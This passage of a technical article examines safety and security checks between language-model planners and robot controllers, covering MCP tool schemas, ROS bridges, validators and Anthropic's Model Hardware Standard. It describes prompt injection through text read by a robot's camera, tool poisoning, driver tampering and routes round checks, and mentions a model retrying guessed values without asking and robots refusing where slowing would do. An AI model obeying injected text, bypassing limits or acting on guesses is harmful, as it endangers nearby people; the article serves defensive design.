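# Safety checks between AI planners and robot controllers, and the security of the Model Context Protocol as their interface

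## Planners, controllers and the Model Context Protocol

A language-directed robot takes instructions in ordinary speech or text, and a large language model works out what the robot should do. In most designs the model chooses from functions that engineers have written, such as "drive to this point" or "close the gripper", and conventional control software turns each choice into motion, so the model never drives a motor itself. The model and the software that runs it are together called the planner. The software and electronics that move the motors, many times a second, are the low-level controller. Engineers can place a verification layer between the two, which is software or hardware that allows, changes or blocks each action the planner proposes.

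Many of these robots now offer their functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to find and use outside tools and data. The protocol includes nothing specific to robots, such as units of distance, speeds or a way to represent a person in the robot's path, so whoever connects a robot to it has to add these.

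### Layers and their speeds

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop in which a planner works. In each turn, the software gathers the instructions and new sensor data, the model reads them and names one function to call, and the software executes the call and appends the result. The task ends when the model replies without naming a function. The design allows only one call per turn because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

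Below the planner, motion-planning software finds a path and a speed along it. The low-level controller follows that path, and a motor drive regulates the current in each motor. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, explains the split with the example of a robot finger touching a hard surface. The force may rise before a large model has processed another camera image, so something faster has to respond.

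How much faster depends on the machine. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) used one of OpenAI's newest models to control a robot arm and recorded the time between its calls. *MOMO* (2026), a system for adjusting a robot's skills by touch, speech or screen, measured the delay from a spoken-language command to the adapted motion plan. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a construction machine whose upper controller sets a safe speed and steering angle, which the lower controller holds for 25 of its steps. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed robot built for fast movement. The last column below converts each cycle into the distance a robot covers at 1 m/s.

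| Layer | System | Time per cycle | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, large reasoning model | *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* | 15–25 s | 15–25 m |
| Planner, faster pipeline | *MOMO* | 2–3 s | 2–3 m |
| Choice of speed and steering | *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* | 0.25 s | 25 cm |
| Low-level controller | the same loader | 10 ms | 1 cm |
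| Motor drive | *AthenaZero* | 0.25 ms | 0.25 mm |

*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's model turns took one to three seconds, while reactive behaviour such as obstacle avoidance needs a loop that closes in under a tenth of a second. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 2 m during a two-second turn, compared with 10 cm in a tenth of a second.

In a feedback loop, a delay $\Delta$ adds a phase lag of $\omega\Delta$ to the correction of any disturbance that oscillates at angular frequency $\omega$. With a delay of 2 s, the lag reaches half a cycle for a disturbance with a period of 4 s. The correction then pushes in the same direction as the error it should cancel, so a model with that delay can't steady the oscillation.

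A language model can set the parameters of a faster control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of control systems that contain language models, describes a model that supplies new parameters $\theta$ for the control law at times $t_k$, with $t_{k+1} - t_k \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the time the model needs to answer. The fast loop holds the parameters constant between updates. The parameters supplied at $t_k$ are based on measurements from $t_k - \tau$, so they are already out of date when they arrive and become more so until the next update.

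Planners of this kind now lead the main benchmarks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a score of 85.6 for the best one on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, against 64.4 for the best world-action model, a type of learned policy that outputs motion directly. But many simulators pause while the model computes, which hides delays during which a real warehouse would keep moving. On another benchmark, 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took 55 minutes of computation on average.

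One answer is to keep the fast rules out of the model's loop. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) adds a reflex layer beneath the three layers of the classical robot architecture, which make the plan, break it into single actions, and carry those out. A user writes a rule in plain language, such as stepping back half a metre when anything comes within 0.2 m of the robot's front, and a language model compiles it in advance into a short program. On a four-legged robot, handling a reflex added about 50 ms.

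The planner and controller layers are not always cleanly separated. Once during the Astra experiments, the model wrote a small loop that moved the arm briefly, checked the camera image and repeated. The loop ran four rounds in about 4.6 s without calling the model in between, which saved an estimated 45 to 75 s. A safety check designed for single actions from the planner would have received a program instead.

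### ROS 2 and rosbridge

Most research robots connect their components with ROS 2, version 2 of the Robot Operating System, an open framework in which separate programs exchange typed messages. They do this mainly through topics, services and actions. A topic is a named stream to which one program publishes messages and any number of others subscribe, with no reply. A service takes a request and returns a single response. An action is used for a long-running goal, and the sender receives progress reports and can cancel it.

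A wheeled robot typically receives velocity commands on a topic named `/cmd_vel` and publishes its estimated position on `/odom` and its laser scans on `/scan`. Nav2, the widely used ROS 2 navigation package, accepts destinations through an action named `/navigate_to_pose`. A destination sent to Nav2 goes through its path planning and obstacle avoidance, while a command sent directly to `/cmd_vel` skips both.

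Rosbridge is a program that lets software outside ROS exchange ROS messages over a web connection. The open-source package *ROS MCP Server* uses it to connect language models to existing robots without changing the robots' code. A model can then publish to topics, call services and actions, set parameters and read sensors, and can discover which of these a given robot has. This is convenient, but it gives the model access to everything rosbridge exposes unless someone restricts it.

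### How MCP works

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the AI application that a person uses. It holds the conversation, coordinates with the model and enforces permissions. Each client runs inside the host and manages the connection to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools (functions the model can call), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable instruction templates).

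On a robot, the server usually wraps an older system. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, call this a gateway server, and used one to let a model run a drilling machine and a mobile transport robot in a laboratory factory. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, describe a whole humanoid robot in the protocol's terms. Walking, gestures and hand movements are tools, each with a speed setting. The readings for battery level, camera status and distance to the nearest person are also tools. The safety constraints in force and the recent commands are read-only resources.

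MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a simple convention for calling functions on another computer with structured text. A request carries an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the response repeats the identifier with a result or an error. The two most important methods here are `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The first returns the tools a server offers, each with a name, a description and a schema, a machine-readable definition of the parameters and value types the tool accepts. The second runs one of those tools. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) traces the full route of a call. The host sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. The model replies with a tool call, which the host passes to the right client, and the client sends it to the server. The result travels back the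 same way into the model's next turn.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call before it runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% made a tool wait for approval. In the rest, the model could run any enabled tool unconditionally.

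The protocol changed substantially on 28 July 2026. Before then, a client opened each connection with an initialisation handshake to agree on a version and capabilities with the server, and the server could issue a session ID for later requests to carry. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and session IDs. Each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and client capabilities in a field named `_meta`. Servers must also answer a `server/discover` request about what they support, though clients need not send one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, developers had asked for independent requests so that any copy of a server could answer them. The revision also affects security. Many robotics papers still describe the old arrangement. In *AgentRob* (2026), from February, the client library manages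 the handshake, which was correct at the time.

### A bin for bay 3

Suppose a warehouse robot carries a bin, and a worker tells it to take the bin to bay 3. The robot's server offers a tool for driving, which `tools/list` describes like this:

```json
{
  "name": "navigate_to",
  "description": "Drive to a position on the warehouse map",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
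      "x": { "type": "number", "description": "metres, map frame" },
      "y": { "type": "number", "description": "metres, map frame" },
      "yaw": { "type": "number", "description": "final heading, radians" },
      "max_speed": { "type": "number", "description": "metres per second" }
    },
    "required": ["x", "y", "yaw", "max_speed"]
  }
}
```

The model looks up bay 3 in the map data, finds it at (12.0, 4.5), and asks for the tool with a speed of 0.8 m/s. The client sends:

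```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "navigate_to",
    "arguments": { "x": 12.0, "y": 4.5, "yaw": 1.57, "max_speed": 0.8 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server converts the position and heading into a goal for Nav2, sets 0.8 m/s as the ceiling on speed, and passes both to the robot through rosbridge. Nav2 plans a path across the map and starts to publish velocities on `/cmd_vel`, each with a forward speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$. For a robot with two driven wheels a distance $b$ apart, the base controller splits these into

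$$v_{\text{left}} = v - \tfrac{1}{2}\omega b, \qquad v_{\text{right}} = v + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega b.$$

When the robot curves gently left at 0.8 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, with its wheels 0.5 m apart, the left wheel runs at 0.675 m/s and the right at 0.925 m/s. The motor drives adjust the voltage on each motor until the measured wheel speeds match these targets. When the robot arrives, the server returns a result with the identifier 7, and the model takes its next turn.

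A 12 m trip takes about 15 s. In that time, a navigation controller running 20 times a second sends 300 velocity commands, and a motor loop running at 1,000 cycles a second makes 15,000 corrections. A single tool call leads to all of them. A check at the tool interface therefore has one call to examine, and its purpose is still clear, while a check at the motors has thousands of corrections to examine, with no reference to bay 3 in any of them.

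In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP*, Lee, Park and Kim (2026) built nearly this system in a simulated warehouse with shelves, forklifts and two rooms. When asked to send the robot to the smallest room, one model chose a correct goal in 26 of 30 trials and another in 28. The models failed when they mistook a corridor for a room or misjudged the sizes. A wrong goal can still be well formed, in which case the navigation software has no basis for rejecting it. The schema above doesn't help either, because it accepts any number as a speed, so 80 m/s would pass as readily as 0.8.

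### What a verification layer computes

In general form, a verification layer is a function of three inputs: the proposed action $a$, the state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings, and a policy $P$ that holds the rules. It returns a decision $d$, the action $a'$ that actually goes forward, and a reason $r$:

$$V(a, s, P) = (d,\, a',\, r), \qquad d \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{modify},\ \text{block}\}.$$

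If the decision is allow, $a'$ equals $a$; if it is modify, $a'$ is a safer version of $a$; and if it is block, no action goes forward. Cardenas and colleagues define their validator in almost the same way, but with only allow and block as outcomes, and they return the reason to the model so that it can plan again.

The rules that Bajrami and colleagues wrote for their humanoid show why the third outcome is useful. When a person is less than 1.0 m away, the robot may move at no more than 30% of full speed, and at less than 0.5 m it must stop. Suppose the warehouse robot, with a top speed of 1.0 m/s, follows the same rules and receives the same call for 0.8 m/s. If the nearest person is 3 m away, the check allows the call. At 0.9 m it cuts the speed to 0.3 m/s, and at 0.4 m it blocks the call and stops the robot. Bajrami and colleagues class an outright refusal at 0.9 m as an error, which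 they call overcompliance, because a robot that stops when slowing down would be enough is not very useful.

Modifying a command works well for speed, because slower is usually safer, but poorly for destinations. If a goal lies outside the permitted area, blocking it is better than moving it to the nearest permitted point, which would send the robot somewhere nobody asked for.

MCP has a place for the reason. A request for an unknown tool, or one with a malformed structure, gets a protocol error. A call that fails for reasons the model might fix, such as a value out of range, gets an ordinary result with an error flag, which clients should pass to the model:

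```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Blocked: person at 0.4 m. Retry when the path is clear."
    }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

In the laboratory factory, when a model received an error of this kind about an unsupported drill size, it asked the user to choose another size, and the job went ahead.

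The check has to get the state $s$ from the robot's own sensors, because the request for bay 3 doesn't say where the robot is or who is near it, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says a server must not infer anything from earlier requests. The check's answer can also become outdated. If it runs only once, when the call arrives, it will already have approved the trip when a worker steps into the aisle nine seconds after the robot sets off.

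A check can therefore also run repeatedly at a lower level of the system. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) describes one such design for ROS 2. Monitors intercept messages between programs and send each one to a separate component, the oracle, which holds the rules. The monitor forwards the message only after the oracle returns a verdict. Because the monitor and oracle are separate, engineers can change the rules, or the formal language that expresses them, without changing how the robot's programs connect. However, the check delays every intercepted message.

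### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and mistakes, and "security" for protection against deliberate attacks. A model that writes 8.0 instead of 0.8 by mistake is a safety problem. It is a security problem if a stranger attaches a printed notice to a shelf so that the model reads it through the robot's camera and obeys it. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction.

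*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, argues that earlier surveys of language models in robotics mostly treated safety as reliable operation and neglected adversaries. It also explains why filters built for chatbots transfer poorly to robots. Some text is harmful in any context, but "move forward" is harmless in an open hall and catastrophic near a cliff edge or a person. This dependence on context applies to both accidents and attacks, which is why the definition above includes the state.

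The same check can guard against both accidents and attacks. A speed limit blocks a command of 8.0 m/s whether it came from a mistake or an attacker. But an attacker can deliberately look for gaps in the rules. An attacker who learns that the check tests only speed can send the robot to the wrong bay at 0.8 m/s, which is within the limit, or look for a way to control the wheels that bypasses the check.

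There are three main views on where the safety check belongs. The first is to check at the tool interface, where each action arrives as a named function with explicit parameters that ordinary code can compare with a list and a set of limits. The second is to use reasoning to check the whole plan against rules for the situation, because steps that are harmless individually can be dangerous in sequence. The third is to check in the controller and the hardware, which act at the speed of the motors and can enforce a limit regardless of what the software above them sends.

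## Checking commands at the tool interface

The case for checking commands at the tool interface is that the interface can limit which commands a model can send. If engineers offer the model only skills they have written and tested, it may still choose the wrong skill or object, but it can't send motor commands directly and so can't issue a malformed motion.

In the warehouse example, the schema for `navigate_to` accepted 80 m/s as readily as 0.8. JSON Schema, the notation in which MCP tools describe their parameters, has a keyword for this: adding `"maximum": 1.0` to the speed makes 80 invalid. Engineers can go further and remove the speed and the coordinates altogether:

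```json
{
  "name": "go_to_bay",
  "description": "Drive to a numbered bay at the site speed limit",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "bay": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["bay_1", "bay_2", "bay_3", "bay_4"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["bay"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This tool has four valid calls, one for each destination, and engineers can try them all before they connect a model. A schema only describes valid calls, so the server still has to check each incoming call against it, but that takes little code. Limiting the destinations makes the tool less flexible, since a worker who wants the bin left beside the forklift in aisle 2 can't have that until somebody writes another tool.

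### Broad tools and write permissions

*ROS MCP Server* has broad tools instead. In an earlier version, the `publish_once` tool lets the model choose the topic, message type and content. The example in the tool's description is a forward speed of 1.0 m/s on `/cmd_vel`, the topic that bypasses Nav2's obstacle avoidance. Another tool, `publish_for_durations`, sends a series of messages with set pauses between them, so a model can script a short movement in one call. Capping the speed in the schema of such a tool is hard because the speed is a number inside a message whose structure varies by topic.

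Broad tools are useful because nobody can predict every task. In one of the project's demonstrations, *ROS MCP Server* connected Anthropic's model Claude to a production industrial robot and gave it only the technicians' manuals for reference. After a single request to test the gripper, Claude found the robot's custom message types, ran its own tests and reported the cause of an anomaly. With narrow tools, someone would have had to write a gripper diagnostic tool in advance.

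A model with broad access may still use the navigation software. In Lee and colleagues' simulated warehouse, which used the same server, the model sent its goals to Nav2. But the server didn't require this, since its general tools can also publish velocity commands.

The 2025 documentation of *ROS MCP Server* described a way to restrict writing to selected topics and services as "coming soon". The package description for version 3.1.2, from 23 September 2026, lists no such control and mentions permissions only among features that contributors might add. That list may be out of date, because it also includes action support, which the server already has. Even so, users should assume that the server itself restricts no writes, not even to the parameter that sets Nav2's own maximum speed.

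An operator can also restrict access one level down, in rosbridge itself. According to the ROS changelog, rosbridge accepts lists of name patterns for the topics, services and parameters it will expose. These lists are empty by default, which turns the check off. In a bug report on GitHub, a user had listed only a few permitted services to stop remote users from changing parameters, but the code added every service of rosapi, the component that lets outside programs inspect a robot and read or set its parameters. The report concerns a version for ROS 1, the previous generation of the framework, so operators of newer versions should test the filter before they rely on it.

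Some projects rely on restricting network access for protection. OpenMowerNext's *ROS MCP*, a guide for an open-source robotic lawnmower, recommends running rosbridge so that only programs on the same computer can connect, and using an encrypted tunnel for remote access. These measures keep outsiders from connecting, but they don't limit the model, because its client runs on that computer and has permission to connect.

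Other software limits the writes themselves. *Amazing ROS 2 MCP* is also broad, but it can clamp velocities, block chosen topics and try out commands in a dry-run mode. A list of blocked topics has to be complete, because the model can write to a newly installed component's topics until someone adds them.

An allowlist has the safer default, because it excludes anything new until an operator adds it. *ROS2 Connect* (2026), a bridge for operating robots over long distances, relays only the topics, services and actions listed by name and message type in its configuration. The filter does not check values, so if the list includes `/cmd_vel`, it allows a command of 8.0 m/s as well as one of 0.8 m/s.

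*OpenRoIS* (Carrera Villalobos, Arellano and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest default of these projects. It implements an industry standard for service robots, which uses symbolic messages such as "approach the person". Its MCP server starts as read-only. The tools that run commands and set parameters appear only when the operator allows actions, and the operator can limit this permission to named components. A client must also reserve a component, such as a robot's navigation, before using it, so two clients can't operate the same component at once. Even with these restrictions, an AI agent had a small desktop robot greet a visitor while a second robot, from another manufacturer, drove to the entrance.

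These restrictions are all implemented in code. Telling the model the limits in its prompt, as Cardenas and colleagues do with a robot's top speeds, helps it plan but does not enforce those limits.

### Three checks on a pouring robot

The most detailed test of narrow tools comes from Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*. They built a robot that pours water, coffee beans and solid objects such as eggs from one container into another. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, doesn't receive any camera images. Separate software detects the objects on the table and gives the model a list of identifiers, such as `cup_A`. From an instruction like "pour the water into the cup on the right", the model works out a source, a target and whether the task involves pouring:

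$$S = (id_{\text{src}},\ id_{\text{tgt}},\ B_{\text{pour}})$$

Three containers on the table allow only 12 such combinations, because each of the six ordered pairs can occur with or without pouring. The sequence of actions (pick, move, pour, place) comes from a fixed template, which Hong and colleagues call a task graph and which engineers have validated.

If an instruction is ambiguous, such as "pour the coffee into the cup" when there are two cups, the system puts the model into a mode in which it can query the scene or ask the user but has no tools that move the arm. If the user doesn't settle the question, the task stops. Restricting the tools until the task is clear prevents the model from acting on a guess.

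Once the task is clear, every tool call has to pass three checks in the MCP server. The pour tool accepts a target, a tilt angle and a duration:

$$id_{\text{tgt}} \in O_{\text{scene}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{tilt}} \in [0, \theta_{\max}], \qquad \tau_{\text{duration}} > 0,$$

where $O_{\text{scene}}$ is the set of objects currently registered in the scene model, the software's geometric picture of the robot's surroundings. The schema check looks for the required fields and the right types of value. The range check compares the numbers with their limits. The reference check confirms that the object is in the scene. Fixed rules are enough for types and ranges, but the reference check needs a current list of objects, since somebody may take a cup away between two calls.

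Suppose that a jug, `cup_A` and `cup_B` are on the table, the maximum tilt is 120°, and the user wants the water in `cup_B`. The checks would treat these calls as follows:

| Target | Tilt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `cup_B` | "a lot" | Fails the schema check, because the tilt must be a number |
| `cup_B` | 400° | Fails the range check |
| `cup_C` | 90° | Fails the reference check |
| `cup_A` | 90° | Passes, and the water goes into the wrong cup |
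| `cup_B` | 90° | Passes |

As with a wrong bay in the warehouse, the wrong cup passes because the call doesn't include what the user said.

### From a tool call to a motion

After a call passes the checks, the arm's motion still has to be planned. For this, the server links each tool to a template in MoveIt Task Constructor, open-source software that builds an arm's movements out of stages. For a call to pick up a cup, the template generates possible grasps and discards those that the arm can't reach. It then plans the approach, the closing of the gripper and the lift. If it can't connect two stages, it goes back and tries the next grasp. For pouring, the template tilts the container in steps with a pause after each, and limits the angle, the turning speed and the length of the pauses.

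The software then checks the planned motion for collisions. A depth camera and an object detector estimate where each object is, and the software represents the objects as simple cylinders in the scene model. Before the arm moves, the software replays the whole motion in this model, from the approach to the final retreat. It aborts if it finds a collision, a jump in the path or a singularity, which is an arm position where the joints can no longer move the gripper in some direction. The language model then receives a standard error such as `PlanningFailed`, and can retry or ask the user.

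The schema, range and reference checks test the request, and the replay tests the movement. An interface check alone would approve a valid request even if every way of carrying it out were blocked, for instance when a cup stands too close to a wall for the gripper. Hong and colleagues also needed a motion planner and a scene model, so their result supports combining checks more than using a schema alone.

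The replay doesn't model the liquid, so it can confirm that the arm is able to tilt the jug over a cup, but not that the water will land in the cup. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the system also has no feedback to correct itself once the arm starts moving.

### What the pouring trials measured

Hong and colleagues used a UFactory 850 arm with a two-finger gripper and ran ten physical trials of each of four pouring tasks. They compared the full system with a fixed script, which performs the same basic movements in a hand-written order without a language model. They also removed three parts of the system, one at a time: the task graph, the ability to retry after a failure, and the safe pose, a position known to be free of collisions that the arm returns to between risky stages. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

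| Task | Full system | Fixed script | No task graph | No safe pose | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | 80 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Several sources | 70 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Several materials | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Complex scene | 60 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| **Mean** | **72.5** | **50.0** | **47.5** | **40.0** | **25.0** |

The script succeeded in one more trial than the full system on the easiest task, but it did far worse in the complex scene, where the robot had to deal with distracting objects and tighter spaces. Over all four tasks, the full system succeeded in 29 of 40 trials and the script in 20 of 40. If each system's 40 trials are treated as one sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 to 43 percentage points. The full system is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

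A trial succeeded only if the material reached the target container and the robot put the source container back. It failed if the robot spilled the water, and also if the collision check correctly stopped a dangerous motion and the robot found no alternative. These percentages therefore measure how often the robot finished its task, and a safer system could score lower.

The trials also don't isolate the effect of schema validation, because every version with a language model kept the schema, range and reference checks, as well as the collision check. Hong and colleagues don't report how many calls the checks rejected. To find out what the checks contribute, someone would have to switch them off, probably in simulation, and count the bad commands that reach the motion planner. A current model may rarely send a malformed call. If so, the schema check would still be worth having for the rare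 case, but it wouldn't explain the robot's success rate.

Without retries, the robot finished only a quarter of its tasks. Many trials ended on temporary failures, where the arm couldn't reach the first grasp it tried or had too little clearance, but another grasp would have worked. An engineer who adds a strict check without a way to recover when a command fails it may end up with a robot that completes so few tasks that its operators turn the check off.

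Hong and colleagues also tested the system on moving an apple or an orange into a bowl, which required only a new tool schema and a new motion template. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the other, the software estimated an object's position incorrectly near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm collided while reaching to grasp. The collision check had tested the motion against an inaccurate scene model, a general problem for checks of this kind.

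### Limits inside the function

Hong and colleagues check a call before the function behind the tool runs. Engineers can also write limits into the function itself, as Vieira da Silva and colleagues do for manufacturing. Formal models are the usual way to describe what machines can do in that field, but specialists need a long time to build them. Vieira da Silva and colleagues replace these models with MCP tools whose comments explain their purpose and units in plain language. Limits that concern a single function become assertions, lines of code that stop the function when a condition is false. For example, a drilling function can assert that the diameter is at most 50 and return an error if a call asks for more.

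An assertion can't enforce a rule that spans several functions. Vieira da Silva and colleagues put such rules in the tool descriptions, with wording like "may only be used after Capability X", so enforcement depends on the model following them reliably. An attacker who can edit a description can also insert malicious instructions, which is known as tool poisoning.

In their drilling task, for example, the model first calls a tool that looks up the right spindle speed for the material and drill size, then passes that speed to the drilling tool. The model did this correctly in the laboratory, but only the tool descriptions led it to do the lookup first. An engineer could remove this dependence on the descriptions by putting the lookup inside the drilling function. The model would then supply only a material and a diameter, so it could not supply a wrong speed. Engineers can replace many rules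 about the order of calls with narrower, combined tools like this one, but the number of such tools grows quickly as tasks become more varied.

In another of their four scenarios, the user asked for "stainless steel", but the lookup table had only "stainless". After the tool returned an error, the model guessed the match and tried again without asking the user. The guess was correct, but when a drill size was unsupported, the model had asked the user instead. Retrying is risky because a model can try other values until one passes, and a range check accepts any value within the range, including one that is wrong for the job. Engineers may want to let a model retry a failed motion automatically, as on the pouring robot, but require a person to confirm any change to what the robot is making or where it is going.

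In *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)*, Lee and Lau (2025) propose building such checks into a general protocol for robots. Each sensor, action and setting has a path, such as `/sensor/pose`, which a client can read, write, execute or subscribe to. The software checks every message against the schema for its path and rejects out-of-range values. Access lists determine which paths each user can reach. An adapter connects the protocol to MCP so that a language model can use it. Lee and Lau describe the design but report no experiments.

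In one of their examples, a client can change the robot's maximum speed by writing to `/param/speed_limit`. The software rejects values outside an allowed range, but within that range the limit is an ordinary setting, so only the range protects people. Suppose the range goes up to 1.5 m/s and a supervisor sets the limit to 0.5 m/s because visitors are on the floor. If the planner can write to the same path, it can raise the limit back to 1.5 m/s and the software will accept the change. The access list should therefore let the planner read this path but not write to it.

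### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) places the limits further down, in the device driver, the software that translates between a computer and a particular piece of hardware. The standard began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic opened a research preview on 27 August 2026 to a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers.

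MHS is mainly meant to save integration work. Laboratory machines from different makers usually have their own programming interfaces, and connecting them can take specialists weeks or months. According to Anthropic, MHS reduces this to hours or minutes. Each device gets a standard driver with two basic commands. A read returns a value, such as the current temperature, and a write changes one, such as the target temperature. Devices also announce themselves in a common format so an agent can find them on a network.

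Reading and writing alone would be about as broad as publishing to any ROS topic. MHS differs because each device also comes with information and limits. Some facts that an agent needs aren't in any code and may exist only in a paper manual or a technician's memory. For example, the weight of a robot arm affects how to move it safely. An MHS driver has tags that hold such facts in ordinary language. Users can fill in the tags themselves, or an agent can interview them about their equipment. From the tags, the driver generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the system will enforce.

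Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes the support that Amazon Web Services is building for the standard. Devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops. A bound is a range of permitted values, while an interlock blocks an action under certain conditions, such as spinning a centrifuge while its lid is open. Agents inherit these declarations and operate within them by default. The words "by default" leave open whether an operator or an agent can lift a limit.

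An agent can reach the driver through MCP, through commands typed on a command line, or through code files that call the device's functions directly. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that MHS is built on MCP, but a laboratory that set limits only in an MCP server would leave commands from the command line and code files unchecked.

### Why code files need limits in the driver

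Code files are the hardest case for a check at the tool interface. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and used a camera to see how the beam moved, until it could predict the effect. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser as a single command, without any reasoning by the model while it runs. Anthropic recommends such files for long tasks and for operations that have to run faster than a model can reason. The short loop that a model wrote for a robot arm in the Astra experiments served the same purpose.

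The following sketch shows how the parts fit together, but it is not Anthropic's code. The first function belongs to the driver. The loop below it is a code file that a model wrote earlier.

```python
# In the driver
def write(setting, value):
    low, high = LIMITS[setting]
    if not low <= value <= high:
        raise ValueError(f"{setting} must be from {low} to {high}")
    device.send(setting, value)

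# In a code file
error = target - read("beam_position")
while abs(error) > 0.01:
    write("mirror_angle", read("mirror_angle") + gain * error)
    error = target - read("beam_position")
```

When the agent runs this file through MCP, a check at the tool interface receives one call, which names the file. The check can't compare the mirror angles with a limit, because the loop calculates each angle from a measurement it takes while running. A check could read the program before it runs, but it would have to work out the angles the program might produce for every possible measurement. That is easy for a few lines like these but can be very hard for a long program.

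Suppose that the model gave `gain` the wrong sign, so that it is −0.5 when it should be 0.5, and that the beam moves by 1 mm for each unit of mirror angle. The error after each step is

$$e_{k+1} = (1 - \text{gain})\, e_k = 1.5\, e_k.$$

An error of 0.1 mm then exceeds 10 mm after 12 steps. At 50 steps a second, this takes about a quarter of a second, while a model needs at least a second or so for each turn. The driver's limit applies to every write, however the loop calculated the value. It stops the mirror at the edge of its permitted range, and the script ends with an error that the model can read afterwards.

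This protection holds only if the code can't reach the device another way. The manufacturer's original programming interface usually still exists, and a script on the same computer may be able to bypass the driver by calling it directly. A laboratory would have to block that path, or the device itself would have to enforce the limit.

Driver limits can also be wrong because of the numbers used to set them. If a user enters the wrong weight for an arm, the reference file will repeat the error. Anthropic hasn't explained publicly how a tag in ordinary language becomes a limit that the driver enforces, or who has to approve it. Leaving this conversion unchecked seems risky, since a language model that interviews the user could misunderstand a unit and write the wrong limit into every later experiment.

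Limits on one device do not account for the devices around it. A robot arm and a liquid dispenser can each stay within their own limits and still collide when the arm hands over a plate. An interlock covering both machines could prevent this, but the published descriptions mention only declarations by individual devices.

### Results and open questions

Most of the early results come from Anthropic's partners in laboratory science. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments, which measure the effect of a substance at a series of dilutions, about three times as fast as before. Their agent coordinated a dispensing machine, a plate reader, an arm and several cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller for lasers that must hold a precise frequency. When a laser loses that frequency,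 the controller recovers it without human help 99.3% of the time.

The other projects are harder to measure. At the University of Washington, a doctoral student had an agent watch a DNA-copying reaction and stop it at the right moment. The student also connected an arm to a dispensing machine so they could exchange plates without colliding. A scientist at Janelia combined the controls of a microscopy rig that had needed seven separate vendor programs. Genentech tested the standard on a routine protein measurement as a proof of concept.

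These results concern speed, convenience and reliability. Anthropic's announcement has no figures on how often drivers blocked unsafe commands or let them through. Nearly all the work used fixed equipment in laboratories, where people can keep their distance. Robot makers are at an earlier stage. Doosan Robotics is testing MHS with its arms, and Universal Robots plans to add support.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, because the model has learned about the physical world from text and images. At Genentech, foam in the protein samples caused errors that the model treated as software bugs, and the researchers had to guide it to recognise a physical problem. A limit in the driver wouldn't have helped, because nothing the model did was out of range. The standard also doesn't yet work with devices that have no programming interface,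 and Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one.

Security is the least developed part of what Anthropic has published. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement discusses physical safeguards but gives no detail on how the system authenticates agents, assigns permissions by role, isolates the network, protects the drivers from tampering or logs commands. Tampering is especially serious in this design because the drivers enforce the limits. An attacker would most want to replace a driver, since a false one could report normal limits to the agent and apply none.

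Anthropic plans to open-source the standard and publish safety findings from the preview, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that it had done so. Until it does, access requires an application, and engineers outside the preview can't inspect how the drivers enforce their limits.

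## Checking plans against rules for the situation

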